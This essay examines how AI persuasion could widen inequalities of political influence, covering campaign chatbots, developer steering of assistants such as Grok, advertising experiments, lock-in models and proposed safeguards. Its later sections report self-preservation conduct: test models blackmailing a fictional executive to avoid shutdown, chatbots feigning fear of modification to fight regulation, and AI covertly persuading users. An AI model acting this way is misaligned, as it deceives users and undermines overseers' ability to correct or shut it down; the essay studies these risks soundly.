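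Almost all the figures come from companies with something to sell, and they aren't always consistent. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply to its texts. He also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1 per cent. Both could be true if most replies are requests to stop.

Convos' best-known case is the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts used the Convos chatbot to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. By the group's count, it texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from her victory whether the chatbot helped, because the margin was so large and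 there was no comparison group. The case also doesn't show AI helping a poorly funded campaign, since the group had raised $5 million for a similar contest in Pennsylvania the year before.

Other users are clearly underdogs. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Scruples like his could create a further inequality if they keep some campaigns from using AI. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, and a company that organises and raises funds for progressives said the risks of using it to text voters outweighed the benefits. A campaign that avoids AI for ethical reasons is in the same position as one that can't afford it, and the table above shows what such a campaign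 could lose.

Covert operators are using AI too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reports that nine of these were political influence operations, from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and other parts of Europe. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to push the same political view for a week. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that secretly campaigned against new data centres in the United States.

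The wide range of countries fits the prediction that cheap text would bring in new operators, although some of them may have run operations before they had AI. Operators also need more than a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Building a following for those takes time and money.

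This picture leaves out a lot, partly because AI companies can detect misuse only of their own models. An operator who downloads an open-weight model may never appear in their reports. Campaigns also often don't disclose their use of AI, partly because they don't know how voters would react. Without a record of which campaigns used AI and how much money they had, nobody can tell whether richer or poorer campaigns have gained more from it so far.

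## What influence do the companies that control the models have?

The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular assistants already have the audience that campaigns and charities have to find. Even if a foreign-aid campaign and a charity use the same model, its developer can make it produce better arguments for one of them. The developer also controls the answers everyone else gets when they ask the model about foreign aid.

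A company that controls a model can favour one side of a debate without refusing to help the other. For example, its assistant could write leaflets for both a charity that supports aid and a campaign that opposes it. But when a voter asks whether aid works, the assistant could mention the charity's best study and leave out the campaign's, and the campaign would never see that conversation.

### Ways to steer a model

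A developer chooses what text its model learns from, and can leave out some sources and repeat others. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's political answers by training it on scripted Chinese news, and a developer could do something similar to its own model. But training data is an imprecise way to change a model's position on one issue, because the same text affects its answers on many subjects.

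Post-training gives companies more precise influence. Whoever writes the example answers, or instructs the people who rate the model's answers, helps decide what the model treats as balanced.

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for instance, forbids ChatGPT from steering users towards an agenda of its own. But the developer still has to decide which questions are open to debate. Users hear both sides on the benefits of foreign aid, for example, only if the developer treats the question as a matter of opinion rather than as settled.

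The quickest way to steer a model is through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, which users normally don't see. A developer can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, though the model may follow some instructions more fully than others. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, about 65 per cent of people whose assistant was told to argue for basic income saw the policy mentioned, compared with 56 per cent of those whose assistant was told to argue against it. Assistants told to argue against the policy also often conceded its benefits before criticising it.

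When an assistant searches the web, its developer influences which sites it finds and trusts. Politicians have started trying to change what chatbots say about them, partly by publishing material the chatbots are likely to pick up. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have a larger effect than the hidden instructions they tested. A rich campaign can afford more of this material than a charity can, but the developer decides how well the tactic works.

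Developers also choose which topics an assistant suggests. Velez and colleagues estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks for as many people to come across basic income without the news story and suggested questions they added to their platform. The suggestions changed what people talked about without arguing for anything, which is a small example of setting the agenda, Lukes's second face of power.

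Finally, a developer decides who can use its best model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with access to the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began making claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok spread the false claims for several hours and that users soon noticed.

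xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock.

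The company had given much the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same prompt change was responsible.

A single edit changed what Grok, a popular chatbot, told people around the world, although nobody measured whether they believed it. Users noticed because Grok made claims about South Africa in answers about baseball. If it had made them only when someone asked about South Africa, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

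Publishing the prompts was an improvement. When techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* appeared, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies that did so. Two months later, when Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X, the published prompts let outsiders see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours.

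An owner can also influence a model without giving it an order. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering contested questions, such as which side to support in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, when someone asked the model for its opinion, it searched for what the company or Musk had said to match their views. The company then changed the system prompt.

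### Governments and their rules

Governments can steer chatbots through the companies that run them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment. The rules require developers to control their models' answers deliberately, which goes further than the influence state media can have on a model even against its developer's wishes.

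President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" required US federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public. But a developer that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone, and the government's idea of neutrality could then affect ordinary users too.

Concentration among developers can add to the influence of states. A government would find it hard to influence millions of private conversations directly, but it could much more easily put pressure on a few companies.

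### How many people the main assistants reach

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, according to OpenAI figures in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

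Three companies receive most of the traffic to generative AI websites. Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, estimates that in October 2026 ChatGPT received 55.7 per cent of it, Gemini 24.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 11.5 per cent (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*).

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These three shares alone give 55.7² + 24.2² + 11.5², or about 3,820. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Web traffic is an imperfect measure of market share, and Similarweb's figures leave out mobile apps. They probably understate Google's reach, because Google has built Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, where people encounter it without choosing to.

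The rise of AI assistants has created new centres of influence and strengthened some old ones. Few people outside the technology industry had heard of OpenAI before 2022, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. But Google already ran the world's most popular search engine, and Musk already owned X.

Far fewer people use assistants for politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in an October Pew survey, 8 per cent of adults were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half used chatbots for some purpose. AP-NORC's figure of 21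 per cent is higher, probably because it includes people who only planned to use AI and because the question was not limited to chatbots.

People can also get political answers from AI without looking for them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a survey from May that found 15 per cent of voters planned to ask chatbots for political information. Many more were likely to see AI-written answers about the election in Google Search.

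A rough calculation illustrates how much one company could influence an election. Suppose that 10 per cent of voters ask a chatbot to help them decide, that 55.7 per cent of these use ChatGPT, and that slanted answers change the votes of 5 per cent of those ChatGPT users. The last figure is invented. The slant would change about 0.28 per cent of all votes (0.10 × 0.557 × 0.05). If all these voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 0.56 percentage points. That would matter only in a very close election, but OpenAI would not need to spend anything on finding the voters.

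### Advertising inside the conversation

Developers also have a commercial reason to steer answers. Models are expensive to train and run, and advertisers will pay to reach the people who use them. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* that technology companies want to build language models into the whole web because this puts them between users and everything online. They point out that Microsoft was promising "new value for advertisers" in February 2023, when it added a language model to its search engine, Bing.

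In January 2026, OpenAI said that it would test labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not influence the answers. An experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that this separation matters a great deal.

Researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that came up, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

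Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
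| Chatbot listed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference to how many people chose one, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to promote them. With the warning and labels, the share was only slightly lower, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested the labels in a separate study, about three weeks after the version without labels, so this comparison is less certain than one made within a single study.

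The chatbot rarely invented anything, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct. It praised the sponsored books, wrote an average of 67 more words about each of them, and added caveats to its descriptions of the others. The caveats and the flat descriptions of rival books were the strongest predictors of whether someone would choose a sponsored book. The link may not be causal, because the models chose when to use these tactics.

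Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and people the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to give it up, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so they can't have cared much which book they got. A chatbot would probably have less influence over the choice of a car or a mortgage. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

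Developers can probably steer purchases more easily than votes, because someone who is shopping has already asked for a recommendation. In Velez and colleagues' study of stealth political persuasion, which found a weak effect, the assistant had to wait for a chance to mention basic income.

AI companies may also want to influence policies that affect their business. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because AI companies have an interest in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to job losses from AI. Velez and colleagues also tested an assistant that secretly favoured social media. Three weeks later, participants' opinions of social media were still 0.10 standard deviations more favourable than those of a group that had heard a balanced account. Meta and xAI each have a chatbot and a social network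 to promote.

### Who would catch a subtle bias?

An outside audit has the best chance of catching a subtle political bias. An auditor could ask a chatbot matched questions from both sides of the foreign aid debate and count which side its answers favour. Suppose that an even-handed chatbot favours the pro-aid side in 50 per cent of answers and a slightly biased one does so in 55 per cent. The auditor would need about 780 answers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A researcher with a computer can easily collect that many, but a voter who asks about foreign aid twice a year would see too few answers to notice the bias.

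Audits are best at catching sudden changes, because the auditor can compare this month's answers with last month's. A bias present from the start is harder to establish, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Assistants that remember their users may also respond differently to an auditor's new account than to a voter's old one. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't see a system's objectives or its records of conversations.

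A developer could also hide its attempts to persuade users. Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each mention of basic income seemed natural. If a mention at the end of a reply looked forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

Fear of losing users would discourage blatant persuasion more than subtle bias. The stealth assistant's users were less inclined to keep using it, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation was far more persuasive, but it also increased people's ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by about 12 times as much as stealth did. A company that pushes harder may gain influence but is much easier to catch.

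Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, and many people do try other assistants. Claude's share of web traffic rose from 2.3 to 11.5 per cent in a year. In June 2026, Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini. But people won't leave because of a bias they haven't noticed, and some may prefer a chatbot that shares their politics. Rivals may also be no better. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the five models. If every company sold recommendations, switching would do little to protect users.

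Open-weight models offer some protection from the developer's influence, because the developer can't secretly change a copy that someone has already downloaded, and whoever runs the copy writes its system prompt. But the copy keeps any leanings from its training, including those that a government required. Few people run their own model, so open-weight models may be more useful to auditors, who can compare the models' answers with those of the popular assistants.

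A company's promise of neutrality gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to, although it can't reveal a bias by itself. xAI, for example, had to admit that the change to Grok broke its own policies. But a company can rewrite such a standard unless the law requires it.

Bias by omission would be the hardest kind to catch. If an assistant never mentions a charity's best study, each of its answers may still be accurate and polite. An auditor would notice the omission only if they already knew about the study.

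## Could cheap persuasion let one group keep power for good?

Unequal influence is not a catastrophe in itself. If the campaign persuades the country to cut foreign aid, the cut may do great harm, but the charity can keep arguing and a later parliament can restore the money. It would be much worse if winning once made it easier to win again, until nobody else could reverse a decision, because the country would then have no way to correct its mistakes.

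*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) uses "lock-in" for the point at which an important feature of the long-term future goes from having many possible outcomes to having only a few likely ones. For persuasion to cause lock-in, influence would have to produce more influence, and the result would have to be hard to undo.

### How influence could feed on itself

A group that can sway voters can put its allies in government, and those allies can then rewrite the rules on elections, broadcasting and AI. Some of those rules bring the group money, for example through public contracts, and others decide who may use the strongest models. With more money and better AI, the group can sway more voters.

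A developer would enter this loop at a different point, because it already has the AI and the money but needs favourable rules. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes imagines companies using their companion chatbots to fight unwelcome regulation. The chatbots win users' sympathy by claiming to fear being modified or shut down. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that companies may not need to campaign. People who depend on AI, or have grown fond of a companion chatbot, might oppose restrictions anyway, although job losses and misuse could turn others against AI.

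Rose Hadshar describes a broader feedback loop in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Powerful people could use AI to seize control of institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or weaken everyone else's ability to understand what is happening and resist. Success at any of these makes the others easier. Hadshar thinks persuasion campaigns and biased AI advisers probably could not concentrate power to an extreme degree by themselves.

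Even a real feedback loop may level off. Suppose each point of influence a group gains brings it g more, through friendlier rules and more money. A first gain of one point then grows to 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − g) if g is below 1. The group gains two points in total if g is 0.5, and ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, its influence keeps growing until something else stops it.

Nobody has measured g for AI persuasion. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that she found surprisingly little analysis of how AI could erode people's understanding in practice, even though she thinks this erosion may have an early point of no return.

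### Authoritarian states and isolated groups

In Barnes's account of how ideologies compete, religions and political movements tend to grow if they urge their followers to recruit others and discourage them from leaving. Their growth is limited because believers pass on their ideas imperfectly, children don't always adopt their parents' views, and ideologies whose claims are true have an advantage. Highly persuasive AI could weaken all these limits. The ideologies whose followers push hardest to spread them would then win more often, whether or not they were true.

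One possible result is stable authoritarianism. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, authoritarian governments exploit competition between technology companies to get AI companions that persuade users of official views. Within ten years, schools use AI tutors to instil the state's ideology, and researchers run multi-year studies to find which tactics work best. They judge success partly by actions such as joining the party or taking part in a protest.

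Even without a dictator, society could split into isolated groups. People who fear manipulation by a rival's AI might limit themselves and their children to AI that shares their beliefs. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about a quarter of people in Britain and about 40 per cent in the United States said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married someone from the opposing party. Parents like these might well choose an AI tutor by its politics. No group would rule all the others, but each group's leaders could become very hard to challenge from within, and the groups would struggle to cooperate against shared dangers.

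AI could also bring divided groups closer. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of Americans in which chatbots significantly reduced polarisation. However, people who have cut themselves off from opposing views would probably refuse to talk to such a chatbot.

Both of Barnes's scenarios seem to need lasting persuasion, but in experiments most of the effect fades within months. Barnes answers that it is enough for a person to come to trust an AI above other advisers and return to it before the effect of the last conversation wears off. She also expects a point of no return, because once very persuasive systems are common, whoever controls them could take over any attempt to certify which AI is truthful. Truthful assistants could protect people who adopted them before then.

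Barnes herself had doubts. She called her numbers "very made-up", but gave a 15 per cent chance that "highly competent persuasion" would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She used the phrase for an AI with an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source for the next few days, even if that person knew it might be lying. She thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI whose makers fail to align it with their intentions.

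### Why such power might last

Rulers have always depended on people who could desert them. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings would achieve little if AI did the work and the fighting. AI could also go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AI could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions of years, but it doesn't claim that this is likely.

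These arguments are about AI that replaces people, not AI that persuades them. A government that no longer needed workers, soldiers or voters would have little reason to persuade anyone. Cheap persuasion matters most earlier, while a group still needs public consent. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats even the economic route, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome).

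### What a ruling group would do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design*, by Nadav Kunievsky, models a ruling elite that still needs public consent. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies, such as keeping or cutting the aid budget. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite gains H if it gets the policy it wants and nothing otherwise. Its preference depends on circumstances, so it may want the opposite policy later.

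The elite can pay to change public opinion. Shifting a share x of the public costs c(x), and this cost is convex, which means that each further shift costs more than the last. Changing a few minds is fairly cheap, but changing a whole society's views is very expensive. An elite that cares only about the present will pay up to H to win a majority, so the furthest it will move opinion is the distance Δ at which:

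c(Δ) = H

Suppose c(x) = kx² and H = 1, so that Δ = 1 ÷ √k. If k is 100, Δ is 0.1, and the elite can afford to get either policy whenever support for keeping the aid budget is between 40 and 60 per cent. If AI cuts k to 25, Δ doubles to 0.2 and the range widens to between 30 and 70 per cent. If k falls to 4, Δ is 0.5 and the elite can afford to get either policy at any level of support.

In the model, an elite never builds the largest majority it can afford, because it may later change its mind and have to shift opinion back. Suppose k is 25, the elite wants to cut the aid budget, and only 40 per cent of the public wants to keep it, so the elite already has its majority. There is a 50 per cent chance that next year the elite will want to keep the budget, perhaps to please an ally. Shifting opinion by 10 points would then cost 0.25, so the expected cost is 0.125.

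The elite can reduce this cost by acting early. If it spends about 0.028 now to raise support for aid to 43.3 per cent, next year's expected cost falls to about 0.056. Overall, it saves about 0.042, assuming it cares equally about both years.

Over many periods, the elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, where the elite can switch policies without further persuasion. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this shift. The public stays divided and never comes to share the elite's views, but the elite gets whichever policy it wants.

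### Two rivals with the same technology

The incentives change when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An evenly divided public is a risk for the governing elite, because its rival can cheaply win a majority when its turn comes. The governing elite may therefore push opinion to what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" position, Δ away from an even split. Winning a majority from there would cost the rival H, which is all it would gain, so it leaves opinion alone.

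Suppose 60 per cent of the public supports keeping the aid budget and the governing elite agrees. Its rival will govern next period, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the first elite will still want to keep the budget then. The first elite gains 1 now and can expect another 0.5 next period if opinion is beyond the rival's reach, or nothing more if it isn't. The table applies Kunievsky's two-period model to this case, again weighting both periods equally.

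| k | Support needed to deter the rival | Cost of reaching it from 60% | Total gain with deterrence | Total gain if opinion stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 70% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1 |

When persuasion is expensive, the elite's majority is already safe. When k is 25, the elite pays for a larger majority. When k is 4, it would have to persuade everyone, which costs more than it is worth, so it leaves its rival free to reverse the policy. Similarly, in Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest, opinion can stay near consensus when costs are high, but returns to an even split when they are low because neither side can deter the other.

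Cheap persuasion can therefore make lock-in harder if both sides have it. But Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs, while the argument about inequality concerns groups whose costs differ. Suppose instead that k is 4 for the governing elite and 100 for its rival. The governing elite can move support from 50 to 60 per cent for 0.04, but the rival would have to spend 1 to undo this. On these assumptions, lock-in is most likely when only one side has cheap persuasion, for instance if a government keeps the best models from its opponents.

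The model assumes that an elite without rivals rules forever and that rival elites take turns on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't show that persuasion can keep anyone in office. It predicts either a divided public or opinion that is hard to reverse, not a steady growth in one group's power.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Nobody knows how far AI has reduced the cost of persuading a whole population. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a weak effect, and only about 1 per cent of people accept open invitations to talk, which suggests that the cost is still high.

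Kunievsky also assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it. If it drifts back, as it mostly did in the experiments, an elite has to keep paying to hold its 70 per cent. That makes lock-in more expensive, but favours a rich group that can pay every year over a poor one that can afford only one campaign.

AI could make opinions last longer even if no elite steers it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of how people use AI assistants. The assistant matches a user's existing preferences, so the user trusts and relies on it more, and its advice then holds the user to those old preferences. This would preserve whatever influence powerful groups already had on people's views.

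In the model, each elite acts as one person, and only the governing elite can move opinion. Real governments contain rivals, and opponents outside government keep campaigning. Censorship would bring reality closer to the model. In a reply to Barnes's essay, one reader imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper, letting a government spread its own arguments and hide everyone else's.

Finally, the model assumes that a government needs majority support for its policies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America that still holds elections, won by whoever offers people the nicest material benefits, while a small group behind the scenes decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. If votes no longer limit what rulers can do, rulers no longer have the reason Kunievsky gives for keeping the public divided.

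### An entrenched party that lost

Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, used its influence to change the country's political rules but still lost power recently. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party rewrote the constitution and reshaped the courts, state media and electoral system, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) calls the resulting political system the most entrenched in the European Union. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies paid for 87 per cent of the political advertising on Google and Meta in Hungary, according to the Hungarian research institute Political Capital.

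Fidesz also used AI heavily before the April 2026 election. One realistic video showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, then his capture and execution. Two copies together had more than 1.5 million views. In a survey by Political Capital, 73 per cent of social media users had seen manipulative political content made with AI, and it had misled more than a third of those who saw it.

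Yet Fidesz's central message failed. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026, and the opposition party Tisza won the election. Tisza received 55.8 per cent of the domestic party-list vote, but the electoral system that Fidesz had reshaped gave it 141 of the 199 seats (71 per cent), enough to amend Orbán's constitution.

For *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Teczár (2026) interviewed two Hungarian experts about the result. Péter Krekó said that in 2022 more than half of voters had believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front, but that the same techniques no longer worked four years later. Ágnes Urbán thought that researchers had concentrated on people who believed the propaganda and overlooked how strongly it mobilised everyone else.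 Fidesz may also have misled itself, as Political Capital reports that polls by the party's allies reassured its leaders when they needed a warning.

Hungary is good evidence that money, friendly media and favourable rules don't keep a party in power permanently. But Fidesz lost its lead in persuasion partly because Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU the autumn before the election. Falling living standards and corruption also turned voters against the party. Fidesz used AI mainly to make videos and images. It did not control the assistants that Hungarians ask for advice, so the election is weak evidence about a government that does.

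The result resembles part of Barnes's optimistic scenario for 2026, in which authoritarian states use AI propaganda so clumsily that people ridicule it. Other governments may learn from Fidesz's mistakes.

### If the AI has aims of its own

An AI might also try to influence people when no deployer or developer wants it to. *Justice After Identity* (2026) distinguishes between a model that writes as though it wants to survive, one that resists shutdown because it could not otherwise complete its task, and a system that experiences its own existence as valuable. The second could have a reason to influence people even if it had no feelings. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes artificial tests in which several models tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. These tests involved blackmail rather than persuasion, and they don't show how models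 behave in everyday use.

Such an AI would probably gain most from influencing the rules on AI. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. People who believe this might be more willing to oppose a law that would restrict or shut down their companion.

An AI with its own aims would also fit Kunievsky's assumption of a united elite better than people do. Copies of one model could pursue the same aim in millions of conversations, without the quarrels and leaks that weaken human governments. Giving the campaign and the charity equal access to the model would not solve this problem, because the model would be working for neither. Barnes argues that once AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level, persuasion is only one of the ways it could gain power, and people should worry more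 about whether they can control it at all.

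## Which interventions would change the outcome?

The claim is that AI will widen inequalities of influence unless people deliberately intervene. Of the proposed interventions, a speed limit would make each AI conversation less persuasive, an audit would make it harder for a developer to slant answers unnoticed, and cheap access for charities would change who gains.

Making AI less persuasive doesn't necessarily make influence more equal. In the earlier example, a rich campaign holds 10,000 conversations and a poor one holds 1,000, with AI moving opinions by 12.8 points each time. If a new rule halved that effect, the rich campaign would still have ten times as much total effect on opinions as the poor one.

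| | Rich campaign | Poor campaign | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 128,000 | 12,800 | 10 to 1 | 115,200 |
| Both obey the rule | 64,000 | 6,400 | 10 to 1 | 57,600 |
| Only the poor campaign obeys | 128,000 | 6,400 | 20 to 1 | 121,600 |
| No rule, but the poor campaign has three times as many conversations | 128,000 | 38,400 | 3.3 to 1 | 89,600 |

If both campaigns obey a rule restricting AI, the gap between them halves but the ratio stays the same. Both would then do slightly better with human canvassers, who moved opinions by 6.9 points, than with the restricted AI, so the rule can do little more than restore the inequality that existed before AI. If the rich campaign evades the rule, inequality is worse than with no rule. Giving the poor campaign more reach is the only one of these changes that improves the ratio.

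### Labels on AI messages

Labelling AI-generated messages is the most popular proposal and one of the best tested. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Although 94.6 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

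Earlier studies were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought AI, rather than a health authority, had written them. But in other experiments it covers, disclosure made very little difference to the effect of messages tailored to the reader's personality.

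Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Someone can rate an argument as weak because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it. The change in opinion matters more for influence, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that a label made no difference to it in a live conversation. However, Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, which may have made it seem more credible. A label that said only "AI-generated" might reduce persuasion a little more.

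People seem to resist a chatbot's persuasion better when they know what it is meant to do. Letting them read a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its effect, and a brief warning about AI persuasion reduced it by about as much. A law could require political chatbots to show their instructions, but campaigns would adapt, perhaps by writing bland instructions and training the model to persuade, or by burying the important line in ten pages of text.

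Labels still give people true information they may want. But they could also help operators who don't label their AI messages, because readers used to seeing labels may assume that any unlabeled message came from a person.

### Limits on speed, length and false claims

Slowing AI to human pace removed its lead over coached debaters, making this the only restriction known to reduce AI's advantage in skill. But it is crude, because most people who want a long, fast answer from a chatbot are asking for help with work or homework. To avoid slowing them down, a developer would have to tell their conversations apart from political ones. A campaign could also ignore the limit by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

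Accuracy requirements would improve what people learn from AI, but they might not make it much less persuasive. False claims don't seem to persuade people any better than true ones, so a deployer who replaced every false claim with a true one would probably lose little persuasive power. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of accurate claims predicted a persuader's effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims did.

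That makes the requirement fairly easy to meet. Some of the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate, which suggests that developers have some control over accuracy. Since listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, the researchers conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy these systems. AISI calls for better evaluation standards and more openness about how companies train their models.

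Fact-checking cannot catch a one-sided selection of true facts, which is how the chatbots in the book experiment promoted sponsored titles. It also gives power to whoever decides what counts as accurate. In some languages, an automated checker that searches the web will find plenty of state media. If an accuracy rule covers only AI, a campaign might go back to human persuaders who mislead people just as much. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with whatever it replaces.

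### Identity checks

Platforms can make it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts by asking users to prove who they are. This addresses the premise about scale. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks to become more common as AI improves, and list them among the barriers that could keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets. Identity checks would probably have stopped the Zurich researchers, whose 34 accounts posed as people with invented lives, but nobody has measured how much covert influence such checks prevent.

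Identity checks can't stop real people from using AI. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes an imagined public consultation that verifies everyone's identity. Officials have traditionally treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once AI drafts most of the letters, officials can no longer judge from their style or volume how much effort people made, even though every letter comes from a real citizen. Ten thousand verified letters against foreign aid could then reflect deep public anger, or they could come from people who each just clicked a button.

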